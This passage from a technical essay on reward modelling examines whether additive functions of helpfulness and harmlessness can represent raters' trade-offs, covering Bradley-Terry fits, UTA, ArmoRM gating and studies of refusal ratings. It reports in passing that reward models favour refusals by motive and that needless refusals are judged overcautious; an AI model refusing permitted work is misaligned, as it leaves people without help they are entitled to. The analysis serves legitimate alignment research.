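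Raters can exploit this rule. If the 60 cautious raters pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport, although raters would need to know a lot about the other judgements to misreport effectively.

Their theorem covers any influence on judgements that isn't an input to the model, such as which question the raters answered. Suppose a developer pools separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness on A, B and C, and the raters make no mistakes. A is the most harmless and C the least, while the order for helpfulness is the reverse. The developer's mix of questions then sets the trade-off. If 60% of the judgements are about harmlessness, the model ranks A first and C last, and if 40% are, it reverses that ranking.

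Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They used Bai and colleagues' data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the ranges showed where the two conflicted. Ranking responses by the lower part of their range made the model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a language model's safety training.

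### Disagreement, inattention and inconsistency

A single inattentive rater can produce almost the same data as the 60 cautious and 40 pragmatic raters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models the log odds of a choice as the difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention to that pair. Suppose that after careful thought a rater would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, and the rater's attention is 2.0 for that pair, 0.4 for A and B, and 0.2 for A and C. The log odds are then 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so the rater makes these choices 60%, 60% and 88% of the time.

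Every majority agrees with the rater's considered view, but the Bradley-Terry model scores B above A. The model requires log odds to add up to zero around every cycle, because odds multiply under it. The log odds in this data, from A to B to C and back to A, add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Uneven attention thus creates a cyclic component in the data even when the majorities form no cycle. More judgements of the same kind wouldn't help, because many combinations of values and attention lead to the same choice frequencies.

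Real votes show a small effect of this kind. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model. About 8 in 1,000 such simulated datasets would show a share this large by chance. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes combine many people and requests, so disagreement may explain the cycles as well as inattention does. The loss in predictive accuracy was tiny, which suggests that cycles are a minor problem for overall rankings of language models. Cycles could be a bigger problem in comparisons between refusals and risky answers, because people disagree more about harm.

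For *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm, such as one asking which objects people most often use to injure themselves, according to academic studies. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, so the average disagreement is weak evidence of how much people disagree about everyday requests. But helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most in borderline requests. The participants rated requests, not responses, so the ratings show disagreement about how harmful a request is, but not about how much harm a helpful answer could justify.

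Some of this disagreement may not reflect stable views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who gave inconsistent answers in *PluriHarms* and another dataset. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. If their errors were random and cancelled out, removing them would have had a much smaller effect. Neither fitting rule corrects errors that lean in one direction, and collecting more judgements from the same raters would only make the biased result look more certain.

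Fitting a separate function for each rater avoids pooling. This is practical with an additive function because it has only a few free parameters, and one can be fitted to each of the three raters in the cycle with no slack. *PluriHarms* provides some evidence that individual models are useful. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions for 50 other requests were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead.

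A developer who trains a single assistant still has to combine the individual functions. Their average is also additive. For the 60 cautious and 40 pragmatic raters, the average value is 0.64 for the refusal, 0.62 for the partial answer and 0.36 for the full answer, so the refusal ranks just above the partial answer. This order differs from the Bradley-Terry ranking based on the same raters' judgements, and it depends on the assumption that a gap of 0.1 matters equally to every rater.

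## Which trade-offs an additive function cannot represent

An additive function may fit badly because raters disagree, but even a single careful rater with a consistent ranking can make trade-offs that no sum of two curves reproduces. With two attributes, every additive ranking must meet two conditions, preferential independence and double cancellation. These conditions rule out fewer rankings than people often assume. For example, multiplying two positive scores gives an additive ranking, and so does putting safety strictly first on a scale with a few levels.

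### When more detail makes an answer worse

Preferential independence means that the better of two levels on one attribute stays better at every level of the other attribute. Under this condition, a rater who prefers a full answer to a partial one when neither carries any risk must also prefer it when both carry the same risk. Every additive function has this property, because the harmlessness term is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) gives the practical rule that an attribute can be ignored when two options are equal on it.

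A rater can have good reasons to break the rule. More detail improves safe advice about car theft, but it may make an answer that helps a thief worse. On the three-by-three grid, such a rater holds

- (3,3) ≻ (2,3), which requires u(3) + v(3) > u(2) + v(3), so u(3) > u(2)
- (2,1) ≻ (3,1), which requires u(2) + v(1) > u(3) + v(1), so u(2) > u(3).

No additive function fits these preferences, because u(3) can't be both above and below u(2). In Bradley's coffee test, the tasters' majority preference on one attribute also reversed when another attribute changed.

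*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features that an option either has or lacks. The features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but an option with the first three together loses 10. The third feature adds value on its own but lowers the value of an option that already has the first two, so its term in an additive function would have to be both positive and negative. Similarly, the ingredients, amounts and procedure in an answer about a dangerous chemical may each be fairly harmless alone but dangerous together.

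Decision analysts' standard reply to such cases is that the attributes were badly chosen. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the theory of additive functions, notes that most diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, which violates independence. It adds that many authors explain such violations this way.

That reply has some force for the car question. The grid gives (2,1) and (3,1) the same harmlessness score, yet step-by-step instructions for stealing a car are more dangerous than a list of common methods. Suppose the scale went lower and the instructions scored 0.5. The preference for the shorter answer would then only require

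v(1) − v(0.5) > u(3) − u(2),

which is compatible with u(3) > u(2). A coarse harmlessness scale can therefore make additive preferences look like an interaction. Finer scores would not help with a rater who agrees that the two answers are equally risky and still dislikes the more detailed one.

### When a rater dislikes risk-free refusals

Other rankings satisfy preferential independence and still aren't additive. Suppose a rater makes three judgements:

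- (1,2) ≻ (2,1), a refusal with slight risk over a partial answer with some risk
- (2,3) ≻ (3,2), a partial answer with no risk over a full answer with slight risk
- (3,1) ≻ (1,3), a full answer with some risk over a refusal with no risk, which the rater finds needlessly cautious.

In an additive function, the first two judgements require

u(1) + v(2) > u(2) + v(1)

u(2) + v(3) > u(3) + v(2).

Adding the inequalities and cancelling u(2) and v(2), which appear on both sides, leaves

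u(1) + v(3) > u(3) + v(1).

The rater would have to prefer (1,3) to (3,1), which is the opposite of the third judgement.

Double cancellation is the general form of this argument. Let a, b and c be any three helpfulness levels and x, y and z any three harmlessness levels. If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x).

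The three judgements don't contradict one another in the ordinary sense. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a complete ranking that contains them, which in the grid's notation is

(3,3) ≻ (2,3) ≻ (3,2) ≻ (3,1) ≻ (2,2) ≻ (1,3) ≻ (1,2) ≻ (2,1) ≻ (1,1).

In this ranking, more help and less harm are always better. Scoring the responses from 9 for the best to 1 for the worst gives a value function that reproduces the ranking, so a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each response could represent it.

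An additive function can represent a general dislike of refusals, because the analyst can make u(1) as low as necessary. But a rater who strongly disliked every refusal would also prefer (2,1) to (1,2). The rater in this example objects to a refusal more when it carries no risk, so the penalty depends on both attributes. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for refusals would change nothing, since u(1) can already include a fixed penalty for them.

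Of the 42 strict rankings of the nine responses in which more help and less harm are always better, 36 are additive. Of the other six, three contain the judgements above and three contain the same judgements with every preference reversed. If an analyst knows that a rater's ranking is strict and always favours more help and less harm, three comparisons are therefore enough to check whether it is additive. A single failure is weak evidence against additivity, because a rater who answered those three questions at random would fail a quarter of the time.

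### Breakpoints and falling curves

Adding breakpoints resolves neither contradiction. The inequalities involve only the values of u and v at levels 1, 2 and 3, so no pair of curves can satisfy them, whatever their shape between those levels.

The linear program shows these contradictions as positive slack, but the slack can look negligible even when the judgements contradict each other. The two judgements about detail need a total slack of at least 2ε, and the three about refusals need at least 3ε, which is only 0.015 when ε = 0.005. An analyst should therefore compare the slack with ε.

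UTA's rule that neither curve may fall is a restriction separate from additivity. A rater might find full answers long-winded and prefer partial ones at every level of risk. These preferences are additive, with u(2) above u(3), but UTA can't reproduce them because its helpfulness curve may not fall. Removing the rule would let UTA reproduce them, but both contradictions would remain because neither derivation uses the rule.

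| Rater's preferences | Is more help always at least as good? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answers over full ones at every level of risk | No | Yes |
| More detail in safe answers, less in dangerous ones | No | No |
| (1,2) over (2,1), (2,3) over (3,2), but (3,1) over (1,3) | Yes | No |

### Why two attributes need an extra condition

If helpfulness and harmlessness both have continuous scales, responses of equal value form curves on a graph of one against the other. For an additive function, plotting u(h) and v(s) instead of the raw scores turns every such curve into a straight line with the same slope. Lines of equal helpfulness, equal harmlessness and equal value then form three families of parallel lines. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gerard Debreu connected additive functions to this geometry, using a result by G. Thomsen on when three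 families of curves can be turned into parallel lines. The Thomsen condition is double cancellation with "exactly as good as" in place of "at least as good as".

Luce and Tukey (1964) gave an algebraic treatment of additive representations. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, shows that the algebraic approach covers more cases than the topological one. For continuous preferences on connected scales, both give the same conditions for a ranking to be additive. With two attributes, the ranking must satisfy preferential independence and the Thomsen condition, but with three or more attributes that matter to the rater, independence is enough.

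Independence is a stricter condition with three attributes because it must hold for groups of attributes as well as single ones, so the trade-off between any two must not depend on the level of the third (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*).

To see how this replaces the Thomsen condition, add length as a third attribute and write ~ for "exactly as good as". Suppose (a, y) ~ (b, x) and (b, z) ~ (c, y) for responses of equal length. By independence, both hold at every length. Now choose lengths m and n so that the change from m to n exactly cancels the gain from a to b:

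(a, s, m) ~ (b, s, n) for every harmlessness level s.

Then (b, x, m) ~ (a, y, m) ~ (b, y, n). So harmlessness x at length m is worth the same as harmlessness y at length n, and by independence this is true at every helpfulness level. It follows that

(a, z, m) ~ (b, z, n) ~ (c, y, n) ~ (c, x, m).

Comparing the first and last responses gives (a, z) ~ (c, x), as the Thomsen condition requires.

The argument works only if suitable lengths exist, so length must have a finely graded scale. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, independence guarantees an additive function only when at least three attributes have such scales. Gonzales gives an example with three attributes, only two of them fine enough, in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. Word counts may be fine enough, but three-level scores for helpfulness and harmlessness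 aren't. Adding length also wouldn't let an additive function represent the rater who dislikes risk-free refusals. If all the responses have the same length, the length term cancels and the contradiction remains.

Judgements on larger grids can violate longer versions of double cancellation, in which more judgements add up to a contradiction. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no fixed number of these conditions is enough for every finite grid. But for any one grid, linear programming can check them all at once by testing whether the inequalities have a solution. UTA's program does this if every level has its own breakpoint, the curves are allowed to fall as well as rise, and ε is small enough.

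### What additivity does to trade-off rates

For small changes along smooth curves, the trade-off rate of an additive function is

t(h, s) = u′(h) / v′(s),

where u′ and v′ are the slopes of the two curves. The trade-off rate can change with both attributes, but helpfulness affects only the numerator and harmlessness only the denominator. For any two levels of each attribute, therefore,

t(h, s) · t(h′, s′) = t(h, s′) · t(h′, s).

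Both sides equal u′(h)u′(h′) / [v′(s)v′(s′)]. A table of such rates has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of every other row.

The rater from the earlier example, with u = (0, 0.35, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.35, 0.55), has these rates between the breakpoints:

| | From refusal to partial answer | From partial to full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Between no risk and slight risk | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Between slight risk and some risk | 1.00 | 0.29 |

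In both rows, the first rate is 3.5 times the second. Any three entries fix the fourth, so an additive function can't represent a rater with the same first three rates and a rate of 0.10 in the last cell, however strongly that rater feels about completing a risky answer. An additive function can make completeness less valuable than getting some answer, and it can make the last bit of safety worth little, but it can't make completeness lose more of its value when the answer is risky.

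The rank-one rule also works in reverse. If a smooth value function rises with both attributes and its rates obey the rule everywhere, an additive function gives the same ranking. To find it, choose a reference point (h₀, s₀) and set

u′(h) = t(h, s₀) and v′(s) = t(h₀, s₀) / t(h₀, s).

The ratio of these slopes is t(h, s) at every point, so the curves of equal value are the same. Keelin's *A Parametric Representation of Additive Value Functions* (1981) likewise gives necessary and sufficient conditions for additivity in terms of a measure of trade-offs between pairs of attributes.

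The rule shows what goes wrong in Bouyssou and Pirlot's ranking. In the next table, "above 1" means the gain in helpfulness is worth more than the level of harmlessness given up.

| Harmlessness given up | From refusal to partial answer | From partial to full answer |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | Above 1, because (2,2) ≻ (1,3) | Below 1, because (2,3) ≻ (3,2) |
| From 2 to 1 | Below 1, because (1,2) ≻ (2,1) | Above 1, because (3,1) ≻ (2,2) |

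Here each rate compares the gain from a full step in helpfulness with the loss from a full step in harmlessness. The product of the two rates above 1 is more than 1, and the product of the other two is less than 1, so the products can't be equal. This rater values getting some answer more than completing it when the loss is accepting a slight risk, but the order reverses when the risk goes from slight to some. In an additive function, the order of two gains in helpfulness doesn't depend on which loss of harmlessness the analyst compares them with. Wakker gives a version of this requirement called triple cancellation, which uses only comparisons between responses and can replace both independence and the Thomsen condition.

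### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying positive scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so an additive function can represent the ranking a product gives. On the grid, the product is 4 for the partial answer B and 3 for both the refusal A and the full answer C. Rescaled logarithms, with u = v = (0, 0.32, 0.50), also rank B first and tie A with C.

Adding the raw scores would give all three responses a total of 4 and lose the preference for B. Smith and Dyer show how an analyst can make this mistake with a person who values years of life by multiplying quality of life, the square root of the number of years, and consumption. The analyst asks which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1. If the person thinks about quality alone, the natural answer is 0.6. In an additive function, the halfway point should be about 0.45, because the person would give up the same 40 of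 50 years to improve from 0.2 to 0.45 as to improve from 0.45 to 1. Adding curves based on the direct answers can misrank options, even though taking logarithms makes the person's value function additive.

UTA avoids this error because it fits both curves to overall judgements. The risk is greater for a developer who asks raters to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then adds the scores.

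An interaction term in a formula doesn't prove that the ranking is non-additive either. For example,

h + s + h × s = (h + 1)(s + 1) − 1,

which ranks responses in the same order as log(h + 1) + log(s + 1). A product causes trouble when one of its factors changes sign. The function (h + 3)(s − 2) falls with helpfulness when s is 1 and rises with it when s is 3. It therefore reproduces the preferences of the rater who wants more detail only in safe answers, and no additive function can match it.

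OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety scores, either of which can be zero, is an intermediate case. If each score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, an additive function can reproduce every strict preference by assigning these levels the values −3, −1 and 0 on both attributes. Any response with a zero score then has a value of at most −3, below the −2 of the worst response without one. The additive function fails only to reproduce some ties. The product gives every response with zero safety the same value, while the sum gives −3 to a fully helpful one and −4 to a half-helpful one. That difference would matter to a developer who chose the product so that unsafe responses would get no credit for being helpful.

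### Letting the worst attribute decide

Under another strict-looking rule, a response is only as good as its lower score. With four levels for each attribute, the value is the minimum of h and s. Marginal values of 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.11 for levels 1 to 4, the same for both attributes, reproduce every strict preference:

| Lower score | Smallest sum | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
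| 3 | 2.2 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Each row's largest sum is below the next row's smallest, so the response with the higher minimum score always has the larger sum. The sum again fails to preserve ties. Under the minimum rule, (2,2) and (2,4) are equally good, but their sums are 2 and 2.11. No other choice of numbers could keep all the ties as well as the strict preferences. The tie between (1,1) and (1,2) requires v(1) to equal v(2), while the preference for (2,2) over (2,1) requires v(2) to be higher.

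The minimum rule becomes harder to imitate as the number of levels grows, because each step must be worth more than all the steps above it on that attribute combined. If every strict preference needs a gap of at least ε, the smallest steps, counting down from the top level, are ε, 2ε, 4ε and so on. With ε = 0.05 and a total value of 1, at most four levels fit. On a continuous scale, no additive function reproduces even the strict preferences.

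The very unequal steps also mean that raising both scores from 3 to 4 adds only 0.02, while raising both from 1 to 2 adds 2. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it can matter when a developer uses the values as training rewards.

### Putting safety first

Strict priority for safety means that the more harmless response always ranks higher, and helpfulness decides only between equally harmless ones. On the grid, U = h + 3s represents this rule because one level of harmlessness adds 3, while the largest gain in helpfulness is 2. For the car question, the refusal scores 10, the partial answer 8 and the full answer 6. Unlike the sums that imitate the minimum rule, this one reproduces the ranking exactly, because strict priority leaves no two grid responses tied.

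A developer might prefer a less extreme rule that rejects any response with some risk but allows trade-offs among the rest. Marginal values of 0, 1 and 2 for helpfulness and 0, 4 and 5 for harmlessness would represent this rule. A full answer with some risk then scores 2, which is less than the 4 for a refusal with slight risk. Among the remaining responses, helpfulness can still outweigh harmlessness, since a full answer with slight risk scores 6 and a refusal with no risk scores 5.

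If harmlessness has strict priority and many levels, helpfulness can have only a small weight. For example, when several raters' scores from 1 to 3 are averaged and rounded to the nearest tenth, harmlessness has 21 levels. Each of the 20 steps between levels must add more value than the whole range of helpfulness, so if the two weights sum to 1, the weight of helpfulness must be below 1/21, or about 5%.

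When both attributes have continuous scales, no value function, additive or not, can represent strict priority of harmlessness over helpfulness. Each level of harmlessness would need its own interval of values to rank responses by helpfulness, and the number line does not have enough non-overlapping intervals for all the levels. A reward model that outputs one number has the same limitation.

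## Trade-offs that change with the request

Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness describe a response but leave out what the user asked. Suppose a nurse asks about a drug dose, and someone else asks how to track an ex-partner. For both questions, response A (1,3) is a refusal with no risk and response C (3,1) is a full answer with some risk. Raters prefer C to A for the drug dose and A to C for the ex-partner. To match them, an additive function would need

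- u(3) + v(1) > u(1) + v(3) for the drug dose
- u(1) + v(3) > u(3) + v(1) for the ex-partner.

No pair of curves meets both conditions, so a single additive function must get at least one of the questions wrong.

### Why a term for the request cancels

An analyst might try to repair this by treating the request x as a further attribute:

U(x, h, s) = w(x) + u(h) + v(s).

But both responses in a judgement answer the same request. The difference between their values is

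U(x, 3, 1) − U(x, 1, 3) = u(3) + v(1) − u(1) − v(3),

and w(x) has dropped out. It makes no difference how much w(x) captures about the request. To affect a judgement, the request has to change the curves u and v themselves, which makes it an interaction.

The mix of requests in the data determines which question the function gets wrong. Suppose raters are unanimous on each question and 80% of the judgements concern the drug dose. A Bradley-Terry fit predicts an 80% chance that raters choose C on both questions, and linear programming puts C ahead by ε on both, so either function would favour helping to track the ex-partner.

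A trade-off rate that varies with the request doesn't always cause mistakes. If raters would give up at most 1.5 levels of harmlessness for one level of helpfulness on the drug question and at most 0.5 on the other, they would accept a one-for-one exchange on the drug question and refuse it on the other. They would refuse to give up two levels for one on either question. A single function fails only on pairs whose exchange rate is between 0.5 and 1.5.

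### Do people's trade-offs depend on the request?

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 English conversations between 1,394 people from 74 countries and 21 language models. The conversations came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate several answers to their own opening request. Google's Perspective tool estimated the probability that each opening request and each answer was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers then used regression to predict the logarithm of each rating.

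The coefficient for an answer's toxicity was −0.659, so a fully toxic answer would score about 48% lower than a non-toxic one. The interaction between the answer's toxicity and the request's toxicity was +0.244, with a reported 95% interval from 0.078 to 0.419. That interval is only as wide as a 90% interval, but a true 95% interval, from about 0.04 to 0.45, would still exclude zero. Combining the two coefficients, the penalty would shrink from 48% to about 34% for a fully toxic request, though this is a rough estimate because they seem to come from separate regressions.

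People who wrote toxic requests thus seem to have minded toxic answers less, but not to have preferred them. The effect may come from the people rather than the requests, because someone who writes rudely may tolerate rudeness on any subject. Toxicity is also a matter of tone, and a polite answer can be harmful, for example by helping someone track an ex-partner.

The weights also differed between kinds of conversation. Toxicity clearly lowered ratings when participants had chosen to discuss something controversial, but not in conversations without a set theme. But in the controversial conversations, toxic answers were more likely to be rated highest among the two to four answers shown, once the regression accounted for other features. A model fitted only to which answer was rated highest could therefore learn to favour toxicity, while a model fitted to the ratings themselves would learn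 to avoid it.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, study the trade-off between help and harm more directly. They kept the wording of 20 requests fixed and changed only the user's motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to offend a group. Each of 480 people in the US played the user in eight exchanges. In each exchange, they received a full answer, a partial answer that stayed general, or one of three kinds of refusal, and rated on a seven-point scale how appropriately the response balanced help against potential harm.

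The kind of response explained 22% of the variation in these ratings, and the motive alone explained 0.04%. But an effect of motive alone would work like w(x) and cancel out of any comparison. What matters is whether the motive changes the gaps between responses. Combining the published regression coefficients gives these average ratings relative to a full answer:

| Response | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
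|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Refusal that offers something related | −2.02 | −1.41 |
| Bare refusal | −3.05 | −1.66 |

People with a benign motive reacted almost twice as badly to a bare refusal as people with a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people with a malicious motive react worse to refusals. They base this on interaction coefficients from a regression that also includes a term for whether the response suited the motive. In their design, the motive and the kind of response fully determine that term, so the interaction coefficients can't be interpreted on their own. The sums in the table can be interpreted, and their averages over the two motives match the overall effects the paper reports.

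The five responses rank in the same order in both columns, with the full answer first, so a single additive function could rank them correctly for both motives. That may not hold for riskier requests, because the researchers had screened every response for harmful content. The participants also judged the responses from the user's point of view, and an ex-partner would presumably judge them differently.

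The same study tested five reward models and GPT-4o, and the motive affected most of them much more strongly. On these harmless-looking requests, they favoured full and partial answers when the motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious. Participants' average ratings did not show this reversal, which the example of the nurse and the ex-partner illustrates.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *CASE-Bench*, the benchmark pairs 450 requests that look harmful with both a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. *CASE-Bench* reports that context substantially affected whether people considered a request safe (p < 0.0001). These judgements make reversals plausible, but they don't show how people would weigh a particular answer's help against its harm.

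### Separate functions for classes of request

The simplest remedy is to sort requests into classes, such as medical questions and questions about other people's whereabouts, and fit an additive function to each. The curves stay readable, and an analyst can compare trade-off rates between classes. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards are a version of this, with separate features for three kinds of request.

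The drawback is that each class's function is fitted only to the judgements in that class. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an additive function on the three-by-three grid has three free numbers, so ten classes need thirty. A thousand judgements would give each class a hundred on average, but dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, and their class might get only a few. So few judgements could constrain the weight of helpfulness as loosely as the three about car theft did.

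The analyst can pool information across classes by assuming that the curves have the same shape in every class and only the weight of helpfulness varies. The model then has twelve parameters for ten classes, two for the shapes and ten for the weights. But each value is now an unknown weight multiplied by an unknown shape, so the problem is no longer a linear program, and the analyst is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

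Someone also has to define the classes and assign each request to one. In Zheng and colleagues' study, identically worded requests had opposite motives. No classifier can separate such requests unless the user reveals the motive, and a user who claims to be a nurse may be lying.

### Scores that take the request into account

Raters can instead judge harmlessness in light of who is asking and why. A nurse is less likely than most people to misuse a drug dose, so a full answer might carry only slight risk and score (3,2). For the rater in the earlier example, the additive function with u = (0, 0.35, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.35, 0.55) now matches both judgements. The full answer to the nurse is worth 0.80, more than the refusal at 0.55. The full answer to the ex-partner stays at (3,1) and is worth 0.45, less than the refusal.

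Raising the harmlessness score for the nurse is legitimate if the probability of harm is lower. But a rater may also raise it because the nurse needs the answer more. The need makes help more valuable without making the answer safer, so the rater has already made part of the trade-off while scoring. The fitted curves can't show that part, and a developer who wanted to change it would have to rewrite the rubric and collect new scores.

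The remedy also depends on whether raters take the context into account. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), relevant context consistently improved AI raters' safety judgements on one set of requests but made no significant difference on another. Most of the raters were robust to irrelevant context. An AI rater that doesn't account for the nurse's situation would give both full answers the same score, and the contradiction would return.

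### ArmoRM and its gating network

A neural network can read the request and choose the weights. The best-known example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 attribute heads, output layers that each score a response on one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. A gating network reads only the request and outputs a weight for each head. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The reward is

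R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y),

where gₖ(x) is the weight of attribute k and rₖ(x, y) is the response's score on it. For two responses a and b to the same request,

R(x, a) − R(x, b) = g₁(x)[r₁(x, a) − r₁(x, b)] + … + g₁₉(x)[r₁₉(x, a) − r₁₉(x, b)].

The weights don't cancel, because they multiply the differences in score. With only two attributes scored from 0 to 1, the refusal A would score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the full answer C would score the reverse. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness put C ahead by 0.4 on the drug question, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 put A ahead by 0.6 on the other question.

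Training starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, which stay fixed. The researchers first fit the 19 heads by regression to ratings from eight datasets. They use ratings because wins and losses don't show how far apart two responses are.

They then correct for length, because most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses and a gating network without negative weights can't subtract that effect. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

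Finally, they train the gating network on pairwise judgements from ten datasets, keeping the heads fixed and using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM therefore learns to score each attribute from ratings, and uses comparisons to learn how much each attribute matters for a given request.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. On the safety part, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the Bradley-Terry model 87.8. The published comparison includes no version with fixed weights, so the gain could come entirely from the heads and the additional ratings rather than from the gating network.

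### Comparisons with fixed weights

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, trained one head for each of ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy, using an AI rater's scores for responses from about 70,000 pairs. They then combined the same heads with different weights and measured accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
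|---|---|
| Single score, fitted with the Bradley-Terry model | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, weights from an ArmoRM-style gating network | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, fixed weights based on entropy | 88.5% |

The gating network gained half a percentage point over equal weights. Fixed weights did better when they favoured rules with low entropy, whose scores were concentrated on a few values. Li and colleagues had found that rules with widely spread scores were worse at predicting human choices. They object that gating networks need more training data and make it harder to see how much each rule matters.

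Their test is weak evidence about trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, because all ten heads measure safety. Request-dependent weights should help most when attributes conflict and their importance varies. The gating network did score 3.2 points higher than equal weights on harmless requests with alarming words, but it scored 2.2 points lower on a set of requests that a model should not answer.

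A gating network may also fail to use the request. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained models whose heads have no named attributes and learn what to score from pairwise judgements. They measured how evenly the gating network spreads its weights, on a scale from 0 (all weight on one head) to 1 (equal weights). Conventional training on a dataset of questions about topics such as cooking and fiction gave a score of 0.996, so the weights hardly changed between requests. Adding penalties that encouraged the network to rely on a few heads for each request, and the heads to behave differently from each other, lowered the score to 0.157.

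| Model | Accuracy on cooking, fiction and similar questions | Accuracy on a broad dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7% | 83.5% |
| Conventional gating | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| Gating with the added penalties | 70.2% | 83.8% |

On the first dataset, the weights from conventional gating were almost constant across requests, so its gain can't come from adapting the weights to the request. The gain probably comes from having several heads or from how the model trains them. The penalties made the weights vary and the heads easier to interpret, but lowered accuracy by one to three points. In the model trained on the broad dataset, one head specialised in requests for help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities, and was 3.4 points more accurate on its requests than the average head.

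The heads also became easier to reweight. Refitting only the gating network on 50 examples of a new preference, such as creativity, raised accuracy by 25.8 points for the model with penalties and by 0.6 points for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's named attributes may not have covered the new preferences, which is a risk with any list of attributes fixed in advance.

*Pragma-VL* covers questions about images and uses an AI rater that picks one of five preset weightings to suit each request. A reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted total ranked 96.3% of clearly different pairs correctly, compared with 79.1% for a model with a single output. But the correct answers came from the AI rater's scores and weights, so the test measures how well a model reproduces the rater's judgments. The three-output model also predicts the total directly instead of calculating it from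 the other two outputs, so its total need not be additive.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves that a mixture of language models that varies with the request can reach combinations of rewards that a fixed mixture can't. The proof doesn't cover reward weights, but it gives a reason to expect some benefit from varying them too. Whether training finds the right weights is an empirical question, and none of these experiments compares fixed and request-dependent weights on human judgements that trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

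### Each request still has an additive function

Once the request is fixed, ArmoRM's weights are constants and its reward is a weighted sum of the heads' scores. This is more restrictive than UTA, because a weighted sum has no curves. With one head each for helpfulness and harmlessness, it couldn't rank the partial answer B above both A and C for any request, whatever the weights. A gating network that output the steps of UTA's curves could, since it would give each request x its own function

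Uₓ(h, s) = uₓ(h) + vₓ(s).

Even this function can't represent the rater who dislikes risk-free refusals. All three of that rater's judgements concern the same question, so the same uₓ and vₓ apply to each, and the terms cancel as before. An unrestricted reward model avoids the contradiction because its score doesn't have to be a sum. ArmoRM's heads also take the whole text as input, so one of them could include an interaction in its score, but that score would no longer measure a single attribute.

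If the three judgements came from three different requests, functions that vary with the request could fit them all. An analyst who finds such a contradiction in pooled data can't tell whether helpfulness and harmlessness interact or the trade-off changes between requests. Telling these apart requires several judgements by the same rater on one request, but most preference datasets have only one or a few pairs per request. With one pair per request, separate curves for each request would fit any set of judgements in which every preferred response is better on at least one attribute.

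## Adding interactions, and how much accuracy they gain

If allowing interactions makes a function predict new judgements more accurately, with the scores and fitting rule unchanged, the gain is the accuracy that the additive form loses on that data. The size of the gain depends on which interactions the function allows, and some common ones can't represent a rater who dislikes detail in dangerous answers.

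### Pair terms

The most direct extension adds a term that depends on both attributes:

U(h, s) = u(h) + v(s) + w(h, s).

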